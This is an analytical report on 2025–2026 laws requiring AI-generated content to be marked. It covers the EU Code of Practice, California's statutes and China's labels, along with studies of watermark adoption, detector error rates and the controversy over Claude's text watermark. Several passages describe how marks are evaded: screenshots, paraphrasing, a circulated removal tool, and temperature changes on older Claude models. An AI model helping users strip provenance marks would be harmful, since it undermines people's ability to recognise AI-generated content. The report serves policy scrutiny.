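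The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's duty would begin, and extended it to other businesses. From 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for records of origin that follow a widely adopted standard and show users their contents. They may not knowingly strip such records where it is technically feasible to keep them. Websites that let people download AI models may not knowingly offer a system that omits the disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed a disclosure by default, where this is feasible and fits an adopted standard.

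The platform duty avoids most of the accuracy problem that India created by requiring platforms to check users' declarations. Software that verifies a signed record seldom makes a mistake, and a platform has no duty to judge a file without one. The ban on stripping records also addresses the most common way they disappear. But the law does nothing about a fake whose maker removed the record before uploading it. In September 2026 California rewrote parts of the Act.

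### China's visible and hidden labels

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* that March, alongside a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Services must put a visible label on content that might mislead the public, such as chatbot text, imitated voices and realistic images. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, giving the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. The standard specifies how visible labels must look. For example, the height of the lettering on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side.

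Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label content according to the strength of the evidence. If the hidden label is present, the platform states that the content is AI-generated. If it is absent but the uploader declares the content AI-made, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected. This is more honest than a single "AI" label because it shows readers when the platform is guessing. But the measures set no maximum error rate for the "suspected" category, which depends on the least accurate kind of detection.

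The hidden label is also easy to remove, since the measures don't require a signature and ordinary software can delete or rewrite metadata. China instead prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or concealing a label, or supplying tools for doing so. Users can also obtain content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. These rules may deter people inside China whom the police can identify, but they offer little protection against a forger abroad.

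### Who marked images before the duty applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, measured how much companies marked AI-generated images before the EU duty took effect. They chose 50 widely used image generators and made at least two pictures with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for a deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They examined the companies' documentation and any available code, read the files' metadata, and ran the watermark detectors they could obtain.

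| Kind of service | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website using a named model from another developer | 15 | 6 |
| Open model hosted on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | 10 | 2 |
| App or website that does not disclose its model | 15 | 3 |

Nineteen of the 50 services (38%) marked their output. Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 (28%) marked their images consistently. Twelve services used metadata, but only five of them signed it under the C2PA standard. Eight used a watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, and its metadata was unsigned. The researchers therefore found no service that combined signed metadata with a watermark, as the EU's Code of Practice would later require. They may have missed some marks, because they could find public detectors for only two kinds of watermark. Also, when an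 app had no download button, they had to save images in ways that can destroy metadata.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs watermarked some of their own output, but many apps built on their models produced unmarked pictures. Article 50 places the duty to mark on whoever provides the finished system, which may be a small app maker with little expertise. Rijsbosch and colleagues would have preferred to put more of the duty on the few companies that develop advanced image models. Enforcement will also be difficult, because only three of the 40 providers outside Hugging Face were listed in an EU country.

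The study supports the case for a mandate. Marking AI pictures was technically possible and most large companies did it, but most services did not while it was voluntary. The study suggests that the larger companies had their own reasons, such as keeping AI pictures out of their training data. Smaller apps had no such motive, and some charged customers to remove visible labels.

### What changed between the drafts

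The AI Act directed the Commission to encourage a code of practice explaining how to comply. Six independent experts led the work, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared in December 2025. The second draft followed on 5 March 2026, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign have a simpler way to show that they comply with Article 50.

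| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error measures | False positive and false negative rates | The same, plus the success rate of attacks | "Error rate" |
| Confidence shown with each result | Required | Required where feasible | Not required |
| Decline after release | Track it and update detectors | Also re-check detection thresholds periodically | Test regularly and correct known shortcomings |
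| Unmarked detection | Required of companies that provide models | Optional | Optional |
| Marks built into open models | Required | Encouraged for models generally | Encouraged for models generally |
| Proof that a different method is good enough | Not specified | Independently verified benchmarks | Internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist |

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) give a legal reason for many of the changes in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, saying they made measures voluntary where these went beyond what the AI Act requires. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the revision aimed to give companies flexibility and reduce their compliance burden. The legal reason is convincing for detecting unmarked content, since the Act requires companies to make their own output recognisable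 and marks are the usual way to do so. There was also a practical reason for dropping the rule on open models. The first draft's glossary described the security of marks built into them as "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermark's key in some form.

Neither reason explains why the final text dropped the duty to re-check thresholds. The Act requires marks to be reliable, and signatories to the final Code still commit to showing that their marks are reliable throughout a system's lifecycle, so checking whether a detector still works adds little to what the law requires. Re-checking a threshold also takes little work compared with building the detector. The final text also dropped the duty to measure how often attacks succeed, although a company must still assess its marks against attempts to copy, alter or remove them.

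### Two marks and the 200-token floor

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, separates duties that signatories "will" perform from optional measures. Its main technical duty is to mark audio, images, video, and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters accepted that no single technique yet meets all four criteria in most cases.

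Suppose metadata survives ordinary sharing on 30% of AI images and a watermark on 90%. If the losses are independent, at least one mark survives on 93%. A determined forger can take a screenshot, which always removes the metadata, and then attack the watermark with tools like those in the 2024 challenge, leaving a mark on perhaps 4% of images. A second mark helps most with people who are not trying to hide that an image is AI-generated. It adds few false positives because a valid signature almost never appears by accident.

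A signatory may replace the two marks with another method, even a single one, if it can prove that the method performs at least as well. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 50 also let providers rely on one technique if it meets all four criteria. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations to the Act. This is legally correct because a company can decline to sign. In practice, a signatory has a more specific duty than other companies, and in return it has less to argue about with regulators.

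Text on a web page or in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, needs no mark. The drafters considered 200 tokens the shortest length at which current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability", and expect this minimum to fall as methods improve. The figure agrees with the 2023 test of the favoured-word scheme, which caught nearly all unedited texts of that length. The minimum exempts most social media posts, product reviews and short emails, which are easy to produce in bulk and well suited to spam. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* also exempts source code, which is sensible because watermarks work poorly on predictable text.

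### Who may use the detectors

Signatories must provide a free way to detect every mark they use, and it must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and charities always get free access with no limit on volume.

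Text watermarks are the exception. A company may restrict their detector to verified experts because the results may be misleading or of low confidence, but only until more reliable methods become standard. The restriction is understandable, since the worst use of a weak detector is a layperson's confident accusation. But the experts include educational institutions and law enforcement, which can punish people. A university could run an essay through a detector that the accused student is not allowed to use. Another provision could help the student by requiring the company to supply any result on request as a signed file with the time, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the text. The file need not state the detector's error rate or how confident the result was.

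Unlimited detector access for researchers is the Code's best remedy for unknown accuracy. A researcher who can generate marked content with a company's system and run any number of files through its detector can measure both the detection rate and the false positive rate without relying on the company. The Code requires safeguards on access to the text detector but does not specify who decides which researchers count as verified experts, so a company might still favour researchers friendly to it.

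Signatories must also link their detectors by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try one company's tool after another. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries, add a public "signpost" to the content that identifies the right detector, run a shared detector, or use a comparable solution. Querying several detectors can increase false positives. If a service sent each human-written text to 20 companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, about 18% of the texts would be flagged by at least one. A signpost would avoid most of this by directing each text to a single detector, though a forger could copy or remove it.

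### Low error rates without a figure

For reliability, signatories must measure detection accuracy with suitable metrics, "such as the error rate", and show that the error rate is low. They must test on varied samples, including content that their system did not make, and report how the results change with length and subject. As far as possible, they should avoid testing on files that they used to develop the system. These instructions would have prevented some of the misleading results in the early tests of deepfake detectors.

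The Code does not define "low". A company could use the word for the false positive rate that Google allowed in its published tests, which would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written texts, or for the rate of the favoured-word scheme, which would wrongly flag about 30. The Code also sets no minimum sample size. A company that tested 300 unmarked files and flagged none could report zero errors, but under the rule that PCAST applied to fingerprints, the result would show only that the false positive rate was probably below 1%.

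The glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as "AI-generated or manipulated", which read literally covers false positives but not missed marks. The drafters cannot have meant to ignore misses, because the reliability measure also covers how accurately the detector finds marks in unaltered content. But both earlier drafts named the false negative rate, and a company that reported only false positives could now cite the glossary in its defence.

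To pass the robustness tests, the marks must withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. Current text watermarks fail some of these tests, as the WaterPark experiment showed. The qualification "to the extent technically feasible" keeps the measure from demanding the impossible, but makes it hard to tell whether a failure is due to the company or to the limits of the technology. Companies may also assess their marks together instead of one at a time, so strong metadata could make up for a weak watermark overall.

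Effectiveness has no numerical measure. It depends on whether people can reach the detector and understand its results, which companies may test with panel studies but don't have to. Not requiring these studies is a missed opportunity, because experiments have shown that people misread labels and records of origin, and a panel study costs little compared with a watermark.

The drafters did not set a maximum error rate, partly because there was no agreed test for measuring it. Until the EU's AI Office endorses common methods or others gain recognition, signatories test against their own benchmarks and industry practice. A limit means little if each company chooses its own test files, since one could meet it with long, unedited essays while another failed it with short, translated ones. The drafters also wanted to leave room for new techniques and keep costs manageable for small firms. The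 second draft gave the example of live video, where a company must insert the watermark in real time and can't expect the accuracy possible with a stored file.

These are good reasons not to choose a number in June 2026, but weaker reasons to let companies evaluate themselves. The FAA faced a similar gap after the neutron machine, and it set figures and ran the tests itself. Marked images and text are much easier to assemble for testing than bags of explosives, and they present none of the legal problems that Ofcom met with child abuse material. The Code sets up a task force to create reference data and shared benchmarks, but only encourages signatories to help.

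### How the Code deals with decline

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and "regularly thereafter", in conditions that represent real use. Neither Article 50 nor the California statute specifies any testing. The Code sets no interval, so a company that tested every three years could argue that it had complied. In that time, a detector might face attacks that did not exist when it was new. Massachusetts required yearly certification of its breath testers and still got unreliable records, because for years its laboratory had no written protocol.

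The rules for retiring a detector are firmer. A company may do so only if the replacement detects at least as well and can still read the old marks. Without this requirement, the marks in millions of files could become unreadable whenever a company changed its technology. A company that closes down or stops offering detection must hand its detector to the authorities. A replacement only has to match the old detector, however, so if attacks had cut the old one's detection rate from 95% to 50%, a replacement that caught 50% would probably qualify. Backward compatibility could also help forgers, because if a watermark's secret key leaked, the replacement might accept new forgeries made with that key unless it had another way to establish when a file was made.

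A loss of accuracy is harder to catch when the detector stays in place. Signatories must correct substantiated shortcomings that they find or that others report, so a company must address a working attack on its watermark if an outside researcher publishes one. The second draft would have required companies to look for such attacks by updating their assessment of likely threats, tracking how marks held up in actual use, and adjusting their thresholds. The final text only encourages the first of these and omits the other two.

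National authorities could fill some of these gaps. If an authority makes a reasoned request, a signatory must provide its compliance documents and access to its marking and detection systems, so the authority could run its own tests instead of accepting the company's. Authorities do not have to run such tests, however, and the Code does not require companies to publish their results. A buyer, a court or a student accused of cheating may therefore learn no more about a detector's error rate than before.

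The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. That may be frequent enough for the rules on metadata, which change slowly, but two years is a long time for detectors. In the study of images posted on X, the performance of specialised detectors declined sharply in less than three years, although they had no marks to read. Under Article 50(7), the Commission must also assess whether following the Code is enough to comply with the Act. If it finds the Code inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules, which could include a maximum error rate. To make that assessment, it would need comparable figures from the companies, which have no common test for producing them.

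## The marking laws in force, August to December 2026

The EU and California marking duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU duty at first applied only to systems that reached the market on or after that date, because companies had until 2 December to bring older systems into line. California's law applied immediately to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, including older ones.

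The European Commission (2026) counts about 190 signatories to the EU's Code of Practice at the end of July and 266 on 18 November. Of the 266, 219 signed the section on visible labels, which is meant for organisations that publish AI content, such as the jeweller Bulgari. Only 103 signed the section on marking and detection, which is also open to firms that sell marking tools, and 56 signed both. Nemecek and colleagues describe all of the roughly 190 early signatories as committed to providing detection systems, which greatly overstates the number. According to City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no 'silver bullet'*, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major maker of language models that declined to sign. It still has to comply with the AI Act.

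### Missing detection tools

After the laws took effect, Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS looked for the newly required detection tools at 13 companies whose estimated web traffic exceeded California's threshold. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, smaller image generators such as Midjourney, the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno, and TikTok. Seven had no dedicated public tool. The team ran 243 tests, and only one of the six tools it found recognised every image made by its own company's AI.

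According to Indicator, the seven companies appear to be breaking the law. The case is strongest in California. In the EU, older systems still had four months to comply, and only the signatories of the marking section, 82 at the time, had specifically agreed to build a detector.

The existing tools' errors are harder to excuse than they look, because each company chose the mark its tool has to read. When a tool misses a generated image, the generator may never have marked it, the mark may have disappeared when someone saved the file, or the tool may have failed to read it. A journalist checking a suspicious picture can't tell which happened.

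### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Marking text caused much more argument than marking pictures. In early August Anthropic announced that all its new Claude models would watermark their text, with no way for users to turn the mark off. Euronews' *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) reported on 11 August that the marking would apply worldwide. The first notice did not explain the method, and some readers guessed that it involved hidden characters. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, explained that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google's tournament method, and marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe.

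Many users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Within a week, more than ten thousand people had bookmarked a program on GitHub that was supposed to remove the mark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

The most common complaint was about quality. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) is one example, and 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable. Anthropic replied that the model already uses a random number to choose between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and that the watermark changes only where the number comes from. It compared this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead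 of rolling dice. The game is the same for them, but someone who knew pi could work out afterwards how they had chosen their moves.

This is a good answer to the claim that a watermark must make writing worse. It doesn't answer the complaint that words are not interchangeable, but that complaint applies to language models' writing with or without a mark. Nemecek and colleagues do identify one drawback, which is that repeated answers to the same question become more alike if a company always uses the same key. Developers can reduce this effect by varying the seed, the number that starts the random process.

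The Code's drafters also defended watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the group on marking, said quality suffers only in very short texts and the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi, a vice-chair of the group, agreed, according to a Euractiv report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The Code itself instead justifies the threshold on the grounds that detection is too unreliable below it. That is the better reason, because a mark that changes only the source of randomness should not harm an individual answer at any length.

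Other users suspected that the watermark identified them. Anthropic says it carries no information about the user, the organisation or the chat. The published version of SynthID-Text carries none either, but a company could still trace a text by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matched. This would be difficult with short texts. If a company had 100,000 customers and each key wrongly matched three in 100,000 human-written texts, a human-written text would match about three customers' keys by chance. The company would need a stricter threshold and therefore longer texts, which makes secret tracing less practical but does not rule it out.

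The evidence contradicts both the critics who called the watermark useless because anyone could remove it and those who complained that nobody could escape it. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but concedes that a rewrite that replaces every word will. Most real evasion falls between these extremes. In the WaterPark experiment, moderate paraphrasing halved SynthID-Text's detection rate.

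Users had better grounds to fear that others would misread the mark. If Claude translates a report from Polish, it chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark even though every idea is the writer's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. Anthropic says that proofreading alone may leave too few changes to detect, and that a mark cannot be used to tell text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The Next Web (2026) stressed that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text. People who write in a second language are especially at risk of being misjudged, since they have more reason to ask for help with wording. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for not releasing its own text watermark.

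### What outsiders could test

Nobody outside Anthropic could settle the argument about quality by experiment, because that requires the same model with and without the watermark. In September, Nemecek and colleagues ran the closest available test, using the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

They asked each model 500 open-ended questions and collected three answers to each: one with the watermark, one without it from the same seed, and one without it from a different seed. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much ordinary answers differ. They compared the answers' perplexity and had an AI model choose between marked and unmarked answers without knowing which was which. They also gave the models 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and ran the resulting programs against standard tests.

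| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed only | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's preference for marked prose (0.5 = none) | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
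| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC for prose, full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC for code, full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. On code, it made no measurable difference to Gemma, but Llama lost 3.1 percentage points, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The programmers' complaint therefore had some merit, but much less than the reaction suggested.

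The watermark was nearly undetectable in code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it, because the model had so few choices. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies owe users detectable code as much as detectable prose. But the Commission's guidance exempts source code, so the result matters more for other predictable text, such as short factual answers.

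The figures for prose are a bigger problem for the law. At 200 tokens, the length from which signatories must mark text, the detector missed 61% of unedited marked answers. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens, 100 of them marked. At the study's false positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag 39 marked essays and nine unmarked ones, so about 81% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 61 marked essays. The favoured-word scheme did far better at this length in 2023, but only by changing the model's word probabilities, as the critics feared. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the probabilities, but the study used the setting that leaves them alone, which companies say they use. Providers who choose that setting to protect quality give up some detection.

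Claude's detector may do better. The study used small models and a simple detector that averages the scores, whereas Google also distributes a trained one. But outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the mark, whether it switches the mark off for predictable text, or what threshold its detector uses.

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the disputed claims by who could settle them. Anyone can check Anthropic's claims that Claude's text has no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, and outside inspection has supported them. Checking the claims about quality and removal requires Anthropic's cooperation. Checking the claim that the company does not trace users requires an auditor with access to the keys, and no body exists to accredit one.

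The researchers propose five remedies. Companies should release matched samples with and without the watermark, along with a detector that gives scores instead of only a verdict. They should also disclose their settings, including any cutoff below which they leave text unmarked. The other three remedies, which need outside institutions, are accredited audits of keys and detectors, a common test, and a shared way to query every company's detector.

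Disclosing the settings would be easy, and the researchers argue that it would not help anyone remove the mark, since successful attacks don't depend on knowing the settings. The company could also easily produce matched samples, but it could choose flattering ones, so an auditor should supply the prompts. A detector that gave the public exact scores would also help forgers.

The researchers blame the August reaction on the public's inability to check anything. That can only be part of the explanation because, as they acknowledge, Google put an equally closed watermark in Gemini in 2024 and drew far less attention. Claude's users had also just learned that the text they paid for would carry a mark they could not refuse or read.

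### California rewrites its law

On 30 September, less than two months after the California AI Transparency Act took effect, the state replaced much of it with Senate Bill 1000, effective immediately. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the bill's text.

| | From 2 August | From 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of systems with more than a million monthly users | Providers of any generative AI system open to the public in California |
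| Free checking tool | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool", which a third party may supply |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No requirement |
| Minor edits, such as cropping, resizing or colour changes | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Hidden disclosure | Provider, system, time and identifier | Also whether the system created or altered the content |
| Exception for technical feasibility | Covers some requirements for the disclosure | Covers all of them |

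The tool's new name describes it better, because "detection" suggests that it can judge any picture, but it only looks for a particular company's disclosure. Excluding minor edits also makes sense. A photographer who uses an AI tool to crop a picture should not have to present it as AI-altered, and the exclusion makes it harder to discredit a genuine photograph with a trivial AI edit. Replacing a single small object would still trigger the disclosure.

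State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both the bill and the original act, gave reasons for the bill that amount to admitting weaknesses in the act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, Becker said that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation" or ordinary changes such as file compression. Becker also said that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content suspect, whether or not either is true.

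Experiments support that second concern, although the effects were small. Removing the option of a visible label also has a drawback, since a hidden disclosure reaches only people who run a checking tool or use a platform that displays it. Large platforms don't have to display such information until 2027. The bill does not require them to explain that missing information proves nothing, so their labels could bring back the false reassurance.

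The broader scope covers the small apps that left most of their images unmarked in the 2025 study of 50 generators. They may use someone else's checking tool, so complying need not be expensive. Many of these apps build on licensed models, and the bill also changes the rules for licensees. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, it must cut off or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. Providers have no duty to look for violations and little reason to do so.

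The least noticed change may be that the feasibility exception now also covers the rule that a company's own tool must be able to read its hidden disclosure. The duty to offer a tool that lets users assess whether the company's system made a file has no such exception, so a company whose tool fails to recognize its system's images is still exposed to liability. The law still sets no error rate, and Morrison Foerster points out that the duty to collect user feedback is unchanged.

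### A certificate for detectors

In October, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) proposed in *Watermarking* a way to state what a text detector can and cannot do. A provider would publish a certificate before release, attach a signed report to every result, and recalibrate the detector whenever the model, the key or the pattern of use changed. The detector would test whether a text carries the mark of a particular version of a particular company's system, which is a narrower question than whether AI wrote it.

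The proposal starts with how quickly editing destroys the evidence. In a scheme like SynthID-Text, the signal at each token depends on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaces each token with probability δ, the signal survives only if all five are unchanged, with probability (1 − δ)^5. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing 20% leaves 33%.

The length of text needed grows with the inverse square of the surviving signal, because random noise averages out slowly as a text gets longer. A text with 10% of its tokens replaced has to be about 2.9 times as long as an unedited one to give equally strong evidence, and a text with 20% replaced about 9.3 times as long. A company that counted the undamaged positions would overestimate how much replacement the mark can tolerate, because its detector can't tell which positions those are. In a simulation with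 4,000 positions, this method put the limit at 36%, when the real limit was 20%.

The certificate also needs a rule for doubtful cases. The provider first collects marked and unmarked texts of one kind, such as English essays of a certain length and amount of editing, and records their scores. When someone submits a disputed text, the detector estimates the share of unmarked examples that scored at least as high and the share of marked examples that scored at least as low. In the researchers' example, it rules out "unmarked" if the first share is 1% or less, and "marked" if the second is 10% or less. If it rules out only "unmarked", it reports that the watermark is supported. If it rules out only "marked", it reports that the watermark is not supported. Otherwise it reports "inconclusive". The stricter 1% limit protects people from false accusations and requires at least 99 unmarked examples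 of each kind of text.

This procedure guarantees the stated error rates, on average, only if the disputed text resembles the examples. When the researchers edited 15% of the tokens but judged the texts against unedited examples, the detector wrongly reported "not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of marked texts, instead of the intended 10%. This is a serious problem in practice because nobody who finds a text online knows how much someone has edited it. A detector could report "inconclusive" whenever the amount of editing was in doubt, but it would then rarely give any other result.

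Even with the right examples, short texts gave weak results. At 200 tokens and 10% replacement, the simulated detector supported the watermark in only 24% of marked texts and was inconclusive on about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it supported the watermark in 90%. Delbianco and colleagues conclude that a duty to mark does not guarantee that the mark can be detected.

The simulation simplified real conditions. It used artificial word probabilities and a single tournament round, and it assumed that the editor replaced words at random without knowing the key. Paraphrasing and translation don't replace words at random, so a provider would have to measure their effects separately. The error rates apply to a single test, and somebody who submits many versions of a document until one is flagged would get errors more often.

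Still, the proposal would fill an important gap in the Code, which requires signed results but not error rates. Each report would give the score, the two error limits, the number of examples behind them, and whether the certificate covers that kind of text. A student accused of cheating could then see that the detector had been tested on 1,000-word essays but used on a 200-word answer. The certificate would list the languages, lengths and edits for which the detector had worked and those for which it had failed.

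The proposal lets the provider choose the acceptance criteria. Delbianco and colleagues also point out that the Code gives companies a reason not to improve their text detectors. It lets them restrict access because the results are unreliable, so a company that improved its detector would lose some control over who could use it.

### The December deadline and enforcement

An amendment to the AI Act adopted on 8 July, part of a package known as the AI Omnibus, created the grace period for older systems. On the same day, the Commission assessed the Code as adequate for complying with the marking duty, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed on 9 July. Both decisions came more than three weeks before the duty began, so nobody could yet see how well companies' marks performed under the Code.

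The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. They cover source code, output that only other machines read, and certain industrial uses, among other cases. In them, the Commission calls the Code "the only Union-wide recognised practical framework for demonstrating compliance". Signing has practical advantages, though it does not prove compliance. A company that hasn't signed must explain how its own methods satisfy the law, may have to compare them with the Code point by point, and may face more requests for information. Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Because the Code sets no maximum error rate, a signatory with a mediocre detector and thorough paperwork could have an easier time than a non-signatory with a better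 detector.

The grace period ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that providers of older systems now face the same fines as everyone else. On the same day, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large technology companies were having trouble letting people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who had worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

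In early December, Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools could apply for access, as could some businesses that have to check their own output. Anyone could check a file's signed metadata with a free tool, but an ordinary writer whose employer accused them of using Claude could not test the text. The Code permits this restricted access for now.

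Gonzalez reports in Compliance Week that California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can enforce the state's law. Washington State plans similar rules from January 2027. An official can easily prove that a tool is missing by looking for it, but proving that an unreliable mark breaks the law is much harder because both laws excuse what is not technically feasible.

Anthropic has added the watermark to Claude's older models, but warns that six of them may not carry it reliably when a programmer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A customer could therefore avoid the mark without editing the text. Anthropic lists no such weakness for its newer models. An EU authority might take this as evidence that better marking is feasible, but the comparison would be fair only if programmers can change the same settings on the newer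 models.
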